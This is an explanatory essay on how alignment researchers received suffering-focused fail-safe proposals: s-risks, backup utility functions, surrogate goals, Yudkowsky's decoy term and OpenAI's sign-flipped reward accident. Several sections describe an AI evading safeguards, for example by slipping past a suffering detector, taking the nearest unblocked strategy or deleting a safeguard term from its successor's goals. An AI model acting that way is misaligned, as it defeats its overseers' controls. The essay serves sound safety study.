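# How the AI alignment community received suffering-focused fail-safe proposals

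## The fail-safe proposals and the groups they addressed

Suffering-focused fail-safe proposals aim to make the outcome less terrible if an artificial intelligence project fails, rather than to make failure less likely. A small circle of researchers put them forward between 2013 and 2019. Most worked at or were close to the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), whose parent organisation was the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF). The researchers held suffering-focused moral views, which prioritise reducing suffering over creating happiness. They hoped to persuade people who were already working on the safety of advanced AI or funding that work, most of whom worried first about human extinction. It is hard to establish whether those people took up the proposals, rejected them or never read them.

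### The vocabulary

Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its designers or users intend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, used the word slightly differently in its technical research agenda, applying "aligned" to a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. The standard example of misalignment is the paperclip maximiser, a very powerful AI built to make paperclips. Its goal includes nothing about people, so it turns them and everything else into paperclips.

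An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a cosmically significant scale, large relative to the suffering expected in the future. In the Foundational Research Institute's conference talk *S-risks* (2017), Max Daniel used an earlier definition, the risk of an outcome with so much severe suffering, spread across the cosmos, that it would dwarf all the suffering in Earth's history. One of his examples is a paperclip maximiser that causes suffering although nobody wants it to. It runs huge numbers of "worker" programs, which feel something like pain because pain steers behaviour, much as it teaches a person not to touch a hot plate.

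A near miss is an almost aligned AI whose small error leads to an outcome worse than extinction. Suppose the designers include in the AI's goal a description of human-like beings and the conditions in which they thrive, but get the conditions wrong. The AI then fills as much of the universe as it can with such beings living in the wrong conditions.

A fail-safe measure makes the outcome less bad if control of an AI fails, but doesn't make failure less likely. Daniel's toy example was an AI that shuts down by default after a thousand years. The shutdown would do little for humanity if the AI had already killed everyone, but it would end suffering that might otherwise continue for as long as stars exist.

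### Gloor's 2016 report

*Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016), an eight-page report for FRI, was the first full statement of the idea. Lukas Gloor credited the central thought to Brian Tomasik, a co-founder of FRI. He originally subtitled the report "Why 'fail-safe' measures might be our top intervention"; a later version has the milder "In favor of 'fail-safe' measures". Until then, FRI had focused on whether AI safety work as a whole was good or bad for people who want to reduce suffering. Gloor now thought that question less important, because "AI safety" covers so many activities that one can pick out the helpful ones.

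The argument starts from how much has to go right for a utopia. The right group must build the decisive AI, have a satisfactory description of the values it should have, and know how to give it those values. They may also need a correct decision theory and protection against failures that are hard to foresee. Gloor gave no probabilities, but if, for illustration, these were four independent conditions, each with an even chance, all four would be met one time in sixteen. The other fifteen cases would differ enormously in how much suffering they contained, and Gloor wanted somebody to work on those differences.

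Gloor sorted the bad outcomes by how much control the builders have. In the first type, they have full control but the AI's goals are bad. The AI might disregard minds unlike human ones, punish an outgroup on behalf of fanatics, or give every living person a galaxy with no rules about what happens inside it. Gloor even included in this type a classical utilitarian AI, which maximises happiness minus suffering. If simulated happiness is valuable enough, such an AI would let its construction robots suffer, because stopping to redesign them would lose more happiness than their suffering outweighs. The second type is near misses. Besides the miserable creatures described above, Gloor included AIs that have decent values but act on bad prior beliefs or a bad decision theory. In the third type, the AI has goals nobody intended and causes suffering as a by-product of running worker programs, simulating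 Darwinian evolution in enough detail to contain sentient animals, or fighting another civilisation's AI.

The third type led Gloor to conclude that an AI with modest goals could be worse than a paperclip maximiser. A maximiser has a reason to limit its simulations, because every computer it uses for them is matter that could have been paperclips. A "paperclip protector", which only guards a single paperclip, has almost no other use for a galaxy's resources, so it can devote them all to defences and research. The researcher Carl Shulman had brought this idea to FRI. Gloor then argued that reinforcement learners, AI systems that learn by maximising a reward signal, might come to seize the signal and so behave like protectors, which would make safety work on them especially valuable. Gloor acknowledged a weakness in this long chain of reasoning, which is that protectors may be easier to bargain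 with and might take up a maximiser's goals in exchange for something.

The remedies for the first type of outcome were familiar, such as promoting concern for unusual minds and supporting the AI project with the best values. Gloor called the rest "fail-safe".

- **Differential progress.** Researchers solve first the problems whose half-solution would produce a near miss. They might compare methods of specifying an AI's values by how badly each one fails, or ask whether corrigibility (an AI's readiness to let people correct it) lowers the risk of astronomical suffering.
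- **Safety work on the riskiest designs.** Researchers find the type of AI whose failures would be worst and develop control or shutdown mechanisms for it. Gloor's candidates were reinforcement learners and brain-like AI. Other safety researchers might avoid a design as too hard to control, but someone who only needs enough control to exclude the worst outcomes can afford to work on it.
- **Backup goal functions.** If the AI's main goal does not meet certain safety criteria, a simpler and less ambitious goal takes over. Gloor named two difficulties, choosing criteria that people with different values can accept and making sure the backup starts at the right moment.
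- **Dummy goals.** Developers test early systems on a goal that is easy to program, interesting enough to measure progress with, and tolerable if the system unexpectedly becomes superintelligent. Gloor meant this partly for projects that take no other precautions, and admitted that getting such projects to care would be the hard part.

Only the last two fit the strict definition of a fail-safe measure. A shutdown mechanism for reinforcement learners also makes loss of control less likely, and people outside FRI were already building one. In its June newsletter, MIRI (2016) announced "Safely Interruptible Agents", a paper by Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Gloor cited the paper as an example of what to support. Part of the programme was therefore ordinary alignment work from the start, and later interest in interruptibility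 is not evidence of interest in FRI.

### Oesterheld's backup utility functions and Baumann's programme

Caspar Oesterheld, also at FRI, worked out the backup idea for an AI that maximises a utility function, a rule that assigns a score to every outcome. Tobias Baumann summarised the proposal in *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*. The designers give the AI a single function U, which equals U₁ as long as some condition C holds and U₂ otherwise. U₁ is the ambitious function the designers hope for, and U₂ is a cautious one that guards against the worst outcomes. An AI that maximises U₁ alone has a motive to disable any outside switch that would replace U₁, because the replacement would lower its score. Baumann wrote that making the switch part of U might remove this motive. Designers would still have to write a C that actually detects failure and find a U₂ simple enough to trust. One suggestion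 was to make U₂ risk-averse, so that the AI would prefer compromise to conflict with other agents.

Baumann's *S-risk FAQ* (2017) had already explained s-risks to general readers. The broader programme that followed, worst-case AI safety, covered technical AI safety work aimed at s-risks. It included fail-safe measures as well as some measures for an AI that is under control. The main example of the second kind is the surrogate goal, a harmless goal added to an AI so that anyone threatening the AI threatens that goal instead of what really matters. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld had the idea in unpublished work in 2016, Baumann named and published it, and Yudkowsky independently proposed something similar.

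Baumann drew much of his list from engineering. Engineers duplicate critical parts, as with a spare generator, and add devices that only limit damage, such as fire suppression systems. Baumann wanted an AI to have many such layers, in the hope that at least one would work. He proposed a reward function term that penalizes causing suffering, a separate neural network that detects actions likely to cause suffering and shuts the system down, and a requirement to ask for human approval before creating new sentient beings. He also listed tripwires, which are meant to stop an AI that shows signs of dangerous activity.

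A well-known weakness of such layers is that if one route to a goal is blocked, a capable AI takes the nearest unblocked one. Baumann conceded that redundancy was therefore probably a poor strategy for alignment, but thought it could still work for a fail-safe, because the nearest unblocked route does not have to be good, only to involve less suffering.

Other proposals adapted ideas that alignment researchers were already discussing. Paul Christiano had suggested adversarial training, in which a "red team" searches for inputs that make an AI fail catastrophically. Baumann proposed having the team search for inputs that lead to an s-risk. In a related scheme, one group of AIs proposes a plan to a human judge and another looks for flaws. Baumann added a third group to argue that the plan would cause astronomical suffering. Because these proposals require a way to recognise suffering, Baumann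 also suggested studying how well machine learning can detect it, and pointed to a Cambridge system that assesses pain in sheep. The proposals were preliminary, and Baumann wrote that "many, if not all, of the suggestions may turn out to be infeasible".

### Important, neglected and easier

Gloor, Daniel and Baumann made three claims on behalf of this work, and each invites a different reply.

Daniel argued that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction from AI, since they require only superintelligence and artificial minds that can suffer, and that anyone who worries about extinction but dismisses s-risks should explain why. Gloor wrote of a broad consensus among moral views that avoiding vast suffering is a priority. A year later, in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) examined this consensus more carefully. They distinguished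 outcomes in which a fraction of the population suffers on an astronomical scale from outcomes in which miserable lives outnumber happy ones across all of time. A classical utilitarian would want to avoid both but might accept the first if it came with even more happiness. People can therefore agree that s-risks are bad and still disagree considerably about how much effort they deserve. In *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, Baumann called the choice between s-risk work and alignment mainly a normative question.

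They also said it was easier than full alignment. Gloor argued that avoiding some outcomes is less demanding than hitting one highly specific target. Baumann agreed, but cautioned that the main difficulty may be getting any reliable guarantee about an advanced AI's behaviour at all. If so, a guarantee against torture is about as hard to get as a guarantee of benevolence, and most of the advantage disappears. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* still makes the claim, though it says only that avoiding worst cases "may be easier".

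The claim of neglect was the simplest to check. Daniel knew of no other effective-altruist organisation that explicitly focused on s-risks, though he granted that some of MIRI's work reduced them anyway. Baumann predicted that more money would go into alignment as AI advanced, because companies have a commercial reason to want AI that does what its users ask. Nobody would profit from precautions against s-risks, so he thought it unlikely "that this approach will ever become mainstream". He called this bad news but also a reason to join, since one more person makes a bigger difference in a neglected field. However, neglect alone doesn't show whether people overlooked an idea or considered it and dropped it.

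### The respondents

MIRI had the most developed views of any of the groups on how advanced AI might go wrong. In an October 2013 conversation about MIRI's strategy (Open Philanthropy, 2013), Yudkowsky argued that builders must make an AI safe from the ground up, and he was not counting on any technique that could make an arbitrary powerful system friendly. Gloor's dummy goals were meant to achieve less than friendliness, but they too would be added to other people's careless projects, so a reader who shared Yudkowsky's premise might well doubt them.

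Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was the largest effective-altruist funder of AI safety in this period. Its early recorded contact with FRI's circle was about consciousness rather than AI safety. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, Luke Muehlhauser interviewed Tomasik in October 2016 about which beings are conscious, as part of an investigation into whose interests count morally.

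The remaining respondents were alignment researchers speaking as individuals. Some were in touch with FRI before it published anything on fail-safe measures. Shulman contributed, and Gloor thanked Jan Leike, who later led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, for feedback and edits. Two years later, the topic reached the field's own media with the Future of Life Institute's *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* (2018), the second episode of its podcast series on alignment. FRI renamed itself the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in 2020. It said it left "suffering" out of the new name because academics and others outside effective altruism tended to associate the word with charity or activism (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020).

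| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2013 | FRI begins | Timelines Wiki |
| June 2016 | Gloor writes the report on fail-safe measures | Gloor |
| 2016 | Oesterheld proposes surrogate goals in unpublished work | Center on Long-Term Risk |
| October 2016 | Muehlhauser interviews Tomasik for Open Philanthropy | Timelines Wiki |
| June 2017 | Daniel presents s-risks at a conference in Boston | Timelines Wiki |
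| September 2017 | Baumann publishes the FAQ on s-risks | Baumann |
| February 2018 | Baumann's post on surrogate goals appears on FRI's site (CLR dates the post to 2017) | Timelines Wiki |
| June 2018 | The alignment podcast devotes an episode to s-risks | Future of Life Institute |
| March 2020 | FRI becomes CLR | Center on Long-Term Risk |

### What counts as a reception

A published argument is good evidence of what its author thought but poor evidence of what the author's colleagues thought. Comment threads include more people, but only those who chose to write. Later theorems and experiments bear on whether a proposal works, but its first readers could not have known about them. Grant records, staff numbers and surveys show priorities without the reasons for them, and a negotiated document shows what both sides could accept. Apparent signs of adoption can mislead. Yudkowsky developed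 his version of surrogate goals independently, so the resemblance is not evidence of influence. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, defines AI existential safety to cover risks morally comparable to "or greater than" human extinction, which leaves room for s-risks but does not show that FRI influenced the definition. Silence is even harder to interpret. A researcher who never mentioned fail-safe measures may not have heard of them, may have found them unworkable, or may have agreed and had nothing to add. Some may have thought it unwise to discuss the worst outcomes in public. Daniel also suspected that talk of cosmic suffering and artificial minds was too weird for people to support, and someone put off for that reason would be unlikely to write it down.

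## MIRI's published argument for keeping AI designs away from the worst outcomes

Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, wrote briefly about outcomes worse than extinction in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an entry last updated in December 2017 on Arbital, a website that hosted many of his explanations of alignment. He defined a hyperexistential risk as an AI outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He advised designers to stay far away from any design that would produce such an outcome, far enough that a small mistake would not turn their design into one that does.

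Hyperexistential catastrophes are a narrower category than s-risks. FRI's researchers counted a paperclip maximiser as an s-risk if its worker programs suffered, but for Yudkowsky a hyperexistential catastrophe has to be worse than the paperclip future. The argument therefore covers AIs that aim at terrible outcomes and AIs that someone threatens with such outcomes, but not suffering as a by-product.

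### How a good goal can be close to a terrible one

Suppose the designers write down V, a function that scores every possible outcome exactly as humanity would on full reflection. An AI that maximises V produces the best future available. If one sign in its code is reversed, it maximises −V and produces the future people would hate most. Nearly everything that was hard to build into the first AI, such as its detailed knowledge of what matters to people and its ability to steer the world, is equally useful to the second. By contrast, a paperclip maximiser with a reversed sign only avoids paperclips, because nothing in its goal refers to torture.

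The second danger is extortion, which can happen even if the AI has no bugs. Someone who wants a concession from a V-maximising AI will look for the most effective threat, which is to bring about the outcome V ranks lowest. Unless the designers are certain that the AI is immune to extortion, giving it a complete picture of human values also reveals to extortionists what to threaten, and they may carry out some of their threats. Yudkowsky treated both dangers as cases of a broader problem: describing a bad outcome to a system brings the system closer to causing it.

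### The decoy term and why it fails

One apparent remedy is to design the AI to rank something people don't mind as even worse than the outcomes they fear. Yudkowsky considered the utility function U = V + W, where W makes the worst possible event the existence of a piece of paper with a certain meaningless string of characters on it. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and each row describes a future in which the AI devotes all available matter to one thing.

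| Future | V | −V | U = V + W | −U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good future | 100 | −100 | 100 | −100 |
| Paperclips | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Torture | −1,000 | 1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Meaningless slips of paper | 0 | 0 | −10,000 | 10,000 |

Without the added term W, an AI whose utility function has its sign reversed maximises −V and chooses torture, which scores 1,000. With W, it maximises −U and chooses to make slips of paper, which score 10,000. Everyone still dies, but the outcome is no worse than if an AI had turned the world into paperclips. Extortionists would also switch to threatening the AI with making slips of paper. This is essentially the surrogate goal that people around the Foundational Research Institute (FRI) developed separately.

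Even setting aside Yudkowsky's main objection, the decoy works only if the penalty in W grows with the number of slips, so that the reversed AI wastes any atom it spends on torture. If a single slip triggered the whole penalty, the AI could write one slip, use the rest of the universe for torture and score 11,000. The error also has to reverse all of U. If it reverses only V, the AI maximises −V + W, avoids the slips and chooses torture.

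Yudkowsky objected that U is not reflectively consistent, meaning that an AI with U would not choose to pass it on unchanged when designing its successor. Most goals are reflectively consistent; a paperclip maximiser, for example, would design a successor that also maximises paperclips. But nobody would fill the universe with these slips of paper unless U rated them as terrible. An AI that understands this can protect itself from that outcome by no longer caring about it.

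Suppose the AI assigns a 0.1% chance to the paper event, all of it from sign errors or extortion that would exploit W. Under its own utility function, the expected loss is 0.001 × 10,000, or 10 units. If it deletes W from its successor's utility function, nothing would cause the paper event, and the AI avoids that loss. If the same failures would still occur and now lead to torture, the AI expects to lose 0.001 × 1,000, or 1 unit, so it is still 9 units better off. People, who care only about V, are then 1 unit worse off, because the failures end in torture instead of harmless paper.

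A smaller penalty doesn't solve this. W diverts a reversed AI only if U ranks the slips below torture. But under that ranking, an AI that expects a failure to lead to one or the other would prefer the torture, which gives it a reason to delete W. A penalty of 1,001 would make this motive very weak, perhaps too weak to justify the trouble of rewriting the successor, but would not eliminate it.

Yudkowsky then considered amending the patch so that W refers to an event that people don't care about but that would happen at least once in the ordinary course of history. Deleting W would then leave the event unprevented. If one ordinary occurrence lowered U by 50 units, for example, the AI would lose 50 units by deleting W to save 9, so it would keep W. The designers would also have to set the weight carefully and choose an event that is easy to prevent, or the AI would put all its effort into preventing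 it and neglect V. Yudkowsky gave no example of a suitable event and didn't say whether the amended patch would work.

### An AI without a description of the worst outcomes

Yudkowsky preferred to leave the dangerous information out. An early "Task AGI", an artificial general intelligence that carries out limited jobs for its operators, would not need a complete account of human values. It would avoid all effects on the world that its operators had not approved, including terrible ones, so no one would have to describe the terrible ones to it.

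In the example, the AI's goal could assign 1 to a finished task, 0 to an unchanged world and −1 to any bad outcome, whether paperclips or torture. Reversing the sign would make the AI seek bad outcomes but give it no reason to choose torture over paperclips. The same is true if part of the goal is removed before the sign is reversed, so this design also protects against the partial error that defeats W.

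Yudkowsky thought that designers could keep an AI far from hyperexistential catastrophes, or fates worse than death, but not from ordinary catastrophe. In his view, any AI powerful enough to save the world is one simple failure away from destroying it, much as a calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 is one sign away from −34. Designers can only try to prevent that failure. Hyperexistential catastrophes are a much smaller target, because the AI has to single out particular outcomes that people would find horrible, while most simple goals would only kill us. Since the target is small and the stakes are extreme, Yudkowsky thought it reasonable to keep a wide distance from it and to reduce even tiny probabilities of reaching it.

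The principle affects mainstream research because it counts against making an early AGI learn everything that humans value (V). A system with enough information to work out V also has enough to work out the worst outcomes under V. Yudkowsky allowed that an AI might safely learn from human-labelled examples if death and everything worse had the same "bad" label. But he warned that some simple error might still lead the AI to reconstruct V.

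Two readers who commented on Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* found problems with this solution. One pointed out that an AI that sees no difference between extinction and something worse will not care which it gets if forced to choose, and that it would refuse to let a severely ill person die, even one begging for death. The other doubted that anyone could learn what people value without learning just as much about what they disvalue, because finding out whether someone values not being in pain requires comparing it with being in pain.

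The second objection has become more pressing since 2017, because language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including plenty about what people dread. A developer can hardly keep that knowledge out of the system. At most, the developer might keep it out of the system's goals, and Yudkowsky's argument depends on what those goals single out. The entry does not address how to maintain that separation in a trained neural network, which is a research problem.

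### Patches and the nearest unblocked strategy

A more general objection to patches applies to many of the proposals from FRI's circle. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates it with an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first the AI tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it becomes smarter, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers subtract 100 points for that. It switches to cocaine, and after they forbid the known drugs, it looks into inventing a new one. Its later plans include building a separate machine to administer the heroin, paying humans to do so, and advertising it for voluntary use. The programmers block each plan and all seems well, until the AI is too capable for them to edit. It then notices that it could alter human brains to flood themselves with natural opiates.

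Each penalty rules out the AI's preferred plan, and its next choice tends to be the most similar plan that just avoids the penalty. This happens when the AI searches for whatever best serves its goal, acts in a domain too complicated for anyone to list all the neighbouring plans, and lacks a complete criterion of what people value. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, a programmer can forbid the centre square and check every alternative. The conclusion on Arbital is that designers should have an AI choose among approved kinds of action, instead of letting it do anything not on a list of forbidden ones. Yudkowsky's Task AGI follows the same rule.

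A commenter addressed as Paul, probably Paul Christiano, accepted the argument but thought it counted against the whole approach. The commenter wrote that an AI that maximises something while a makeshift penalty rules out the bad solutions "looks totally doomed", and expected reasonable researchers to be exploring other designs anyway. On this view, even somebody who cared a great deal about suffering would have little interest in a new penalty against it, because the penalty would belong to a kind of AI that nobody should build.

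Baumann conceded in *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* that this problem limits fail-safe measures as an approach to alignment, but hoped that the AI's next choice would at least involve less suffering. How reasonable that hope is depends on why the AI was causing suffering. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* warns that the substitute may be very similar to the forbidden strategy and "maybe just as dangerous". Suppose an AI runs worker programs that suffer because something like pain makes them efficient. If the designers penalise whatever their detector recognises as suffering, the easiest response may be to change the programs just enough to get past the detector, while keeping the pain. Arbital points out that "poisonous" is one simple word but covers an extremely complicated set of molecules, and "suffering" is probably no easier to define. Removing an entire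 capability, such as running detailed simulations of minds, would leave fewer near substitutes but would also make the AI less useful.

Baumann also hoped, in *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*, that an AI would have no motive to remove safeguards built into its utility function. The W example shows that this can fail, since W is part of the utility function and the AI still has a motive to delete it. But this objection applies to terms that cause the event they penalise. Most of the suffering covered by an ordinary penalty would occur whether or not the AI's goal mentioned it. Extortion is the exception, since a threat of suffering works only on an AI that cares about suffering.

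### The reversed reward at OpenAI

Less than two years after Yudkowsky's entry, OpenAI accidentally trained a language model with a reversed sign. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues, describes the accident. The team was training GPT-2, a text generator, to write what people preferred. Human raters compared samples of its text, a second network called a reward model learned to predict their judgements, and GPT-2 then learned to write text with a high predicted reward. A "KL penalty" kept its writing close to the natural language it had produced before. The largest model involved was small by today's standards, with 774 million parameters, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019).

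While reorganising its code, the team introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. The arithmetic is probably as follows. The generator was supposed to maximise r − βK, where r is the predicted reward, K measures how far its writing has drifted from natural language, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Reversing the whole expression gives −r + βK, which rewards drifting into nonsense. Reversing the penalty a second time gives −r − βK, which trains the generator to write fluent text that people like as little as possible.

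The team had told its raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The generator soon produced only such text, even when given an innocent opening to continue. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output", and suggested that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker can pull to stop the production line, would have let a rater halt the training.

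The accident confirms one step of Yudkowsky's argument, that competent engineers can reverse a goal by mistake and the system may still pursue the reversed goal competently. It also shows how an instruction about what to avoid can become a target, because the raters gave explicit text their lowest mark. If they had given every kind of poor text the same low mark, the reversed training would not have favored explicit text over the other kinds.

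The accident is much weaker evidence that a fate worse than death is likely. "Maximally bad" meant the lowest rating for a short passage of text. The model could not act in the world or interfere with its developers, who found the problem as soon as they looked. A sign error would cause a hyperexistential catastrophe only if it went unnoticed in a system that represents human values in great detail and can act irreversibly before anyone checks. One incident is not enough to estimate how often that would happen.

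Harmful training data, like a coding error, can invert learned preferences. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that training a state-of-the-art reward model on 1,000 pairs of answers with harmful preferences, all from one subject area, inverted its preferences in seven other areas. The same data had a less complete effect on the language model from which the reward model was built. In this respect, a learned V seems to lie close to something like −V. But the researchers chose harmful data on purpose, and a model that prefers the worse of two answers is still very different from an agent searching for the worst possible world.

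### What MIRI staff wrote later

Nate Soares, who led MIRI for several years, also expected misaligned AI to destroy nearly everything of value without creating a hell. He sorted possible futures into seven grades from "strong utopia" to "strong dystopia", and credited the main distinctions to Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI. Soares put most of the probability for misaligned AI on a future with little or no conscious experience, but stressed that his estimates were rough and unstable guesses.

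Yudkowsky and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, when Soares was MIRI's president. They argue that people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). In the book's online supplement, *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* considers whether some people might survive and concludes that it is "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. The supplement discusses stranger possibilities to explain why they are unlikely and mostly catastrophic anyway, and warns readers not to let them distract from the main danger.

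*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* discusses partial alignment at greater length. It argues that alignment is not a single scale, so an AI that behaves nicely 95% of the time is not 95% of the way to giving people a good future. In one thought experiment, a superintelligence has every human value except a liking for novelty, and it repeats the same "best" day for ever. In a darker example, an AI might fulfil people's wishes for spite and vengeance along with the nobler ones, and so fill a small world with pain and cruelty. In another, it might put digitised people into a simulation where the first to master the environment become dictators until the stars die out. The supplement says that these are examples, not predictions.

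FRI's researchers could find some support in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, which describes caring about people in the right way as a small target and says that barely missing it would probably be catastrophic. A footnote adds that an AI which picked up preferences indiscriminately from human concepts would care about Hell roughly as much as Heaven. However, "catastrophic" doesn't always mean worse than extinction. The endlessly repeated day is a terrible waste, but the people in it wouldn't necessarily be suffering.

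The supplement also gives a reason to doubt that near misses are likely. Engineers who could give a superintelligence every human value but one would almost certainly be able to stop it from acting before they had finished. This argument is persuasive if skill at specifying values and skill at keeping control develop together, but less so if a hurried company gets good at specifying values and neglects control. The OpenAI accident was small, but it involved a team that could train a model well and failed to notice in time what it was training.

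The later statements are mostly consistent with the 2017 position. Yudkowsky argued that fates worse than death were bad enough to deserve a wide margin of safety, but he never claimed that AI was likely to cause them. A person can hold that view while expecting AI to kill everyone and spending almost all their time trying to prevent that.

### The institute's position and the connection with FRI

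These were the views of individuals. Neither Yudkowsky's entry nor the book's supplement commits MIRI to a research programme, and there is no sign that the institute ever ran a project on hyperexistential separation. MIRI did endorse communication guidelines as an institution in 2019, but they concerned how people discuss the future, not how they design AI. A technical project became less likely in 2024, when MIRI turned towards policy and public outreach. In a comment on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, one reader welcomed the change but wondered whether staff hired for technical work could adapt.

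The entry doesn't look like a reply to FRI. Yudkowsky didn't mention FRI or surrogate goals. He also started with an AI that had a perfect description of human values, whereas the near misses in Gloor's report came from flawed values or flawed reasoning. Even the Center on Long-Term Risk treats Yudkowsky's decoy as an independent idea. Yudkowsky may still have read Gloor's report, which had been public for more than a year. But the entry is stronger evidence that someone at MIRI took the problem seriously than that anyone there had considered FRI's solutions.

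Influence in the other direction is easier to document. In a comment on *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, Gloor linked to Yudkowsky's entry and argued that the main danger was alignment that partly works, and that the worst failures might never arise if nobody tried to align AI. Gloor now favoured, among other things, research on using AI for "pivotal acts" (single actions that would change humanity's prospects) without first fully specifying human values. That is close to Yudkowsky's Task AGI. Baumann was less sure that partial success was the main danger, because a completely misaligned AI could also cause suffering as a by-product or get into conflicts with other AIs. Baumann added that even if near misses were the worst case, it would be unclear whether further alignment work made them more or less likely.

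## What other alignment researchers said in public exchanges

In 2017 Kaj Sotala posted on LessWrong, a discussion site where many alignment researchers write, a link to the written version of Max Daniel's s-risk talk. The link drew 106 comments. The Foundational Research Institute said the talk was meant for people new to the idea, but several commenters had been thinking about AI risk for years.

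The commenter cousin_it started the argument by writing that an s-risk could be more than a million times worse than extinction without being a million times less likely, and asking why everyone shouldn't work on s-risks from now on. Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, gave the fullest answer.

### How much worse an s-risk would have to be

Christiano agreed that anyone who really held the million-to-one view should worry mainly about s-risks. But he guessed that s-risks were about 100 times less probable than existential risks such as extinction, and that the available ways of reducing them were perhaps 10 times less effective. If an s-risk is w times as bad as extinction, the same effort does more good on s-risks when

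w × 1/100 × 1/10 > 1,

which means when w is above 1,000. Christiano didn't work this out in the thread, but it follows from the two guesses. If w is a million, s-risk work is 1,000 times better than work on extinction. If w is 10, it is 100 times worse. Two people can accept both guesses and still disagree completely about what to do.

Both guesses were rough, and Christiano gave no derivation for either. If both are off by a factor of ten in the same direction, the break-even weight could be as low as 10 or as high as 100,000. The calculation also leaves out any effect, good or bad, that alignment work may have on s-risks or that s-risk work may have on alignment. The factor of 10 covers only interventions that were already known. Christiano thought that studying s-risks and looking for new interventions was much more attractive than any of the known interventions, and probably worth some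 resources even for people who weigh suffering and happiness in the ordinary way.

Christiano also thought that even a negative utilitarian, who cares only about reducing suffering, should worry only about "optimized suffering", where something powerful sets out to produce as much suffering as possible. His reasoning was presumably that deliberate suffering would be so much denser than accidental suffering that it would dominate any total. He thought that only two of the scenarios in Daniel's talk, conflict and a category of unknown causes, might plausibly lead to optimized suffering. This criterion excludes most of what Gloor's fail-safe measures were meant to prevent, such as worker programs that suffer and botched attempts at utopia.

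### The trouble with averaging ratios

Christiano's main objection was to the figure of a million. Suppose someone is torn between a moral view on which the worst outcome is two million times as bad as extinction and another on which the two are equally bad. They might be tempted to average the ratios, which gives about a million.

| | View A (50%) | View B (50%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badness of the worst outcome | 1 | 1 | 1 |
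| Badness of extinction | 1/2,000,000 | 1 | about 1/2 |
| Ratio | 2,000,000 | 1 | about 1,000,000 |

A person choosing between two projects needs to compare the average badness of each outcome. Those averages are 1 and about 1/2, so their ratio is about 2. The average ratio is about a million because View A, on which extinction hardly matters, dominates it.

Christiano referred readers to a post by Brian Tomasik, apparently *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* on Reducing Suffering. Tomasik's argument undermines the 2 as well as the million, because neither moral view determines which outcome's value to hold fixed. The table fixes the worst outcome at 1 on both views. If extinction is fixed at 1 instead, the worst outcome counts as 2,000,000 on one view and 1 on the other, so its average is about a million, and so is the ratio of the averages.

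Tomasik gave the example of Jim, who has a happy childhood and dies of cancer at 23. A traditional utilitarian scores Jim's happiness at +10 and his suffering at −1. A weak negative utilitarian thinks the suffering outweighs the happiness ten to one, and could write that as +10 and −100, or as +0.1 and −1. Jim's life is worth −40.5 when the first pair is averaged with the traditional scores and +4.05 when the second pair is, even though both pairs express the same opinion.

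Tomasik preferred to imagine a mental parliament in which factions representing different moral views bargain over how to divide one's effort. That supports putting some effort into s-risks and some into extinction, but not cousin_it's proposal that everyone should switch. *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, by a writer who doubted such comparisons until about December 2023, treats the problem as uncertainty relative to what people experience directly. This seems more useful for comparing a chicken's pain with a person's than for settling this dispute, since people who have felt both pain and pleasure still disagree about how to weigh one against the other.

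### Whether happiness is as cheap as suffering

Some of the disagreement was factual. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, imagined a civilisation that turns matter into computers running conscious programs. He called hardware that produces the most pleasure per unit of energy "hedonium", and hardware that produces the most pain "dolorium". He expected the two to be equally efficient. In animals, the pain of a deadly injury may exceed the pleasure of sex because death prevents far more offspring than one mating produces, but an engineer who wants maximum pleasure has no such constraint. If the two are equally efficient, a traditional utilitarian can be fairly optimistic, because even weak benevolence could lead to more hedonium than dolorium.

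Christiano put the chance that good things can be as efficient as bad ones above 25%. If that chance is exactly 25%, and a good future is otherwise worth almost nothing compared with the worst one, then extinction loses on average 0.25 times as much value as the worst outcome destroys. The worst outcome is therefore four times as bad as extinction. Reaching the break-even weight of 1,000 would require lowering the chance of equal efficiency to one in a thousand. Tomasik's objection has less force here, because the uncertainty is about what engineers could build. The calculation assumes that a surviving civilisation would build these good things in quantity.

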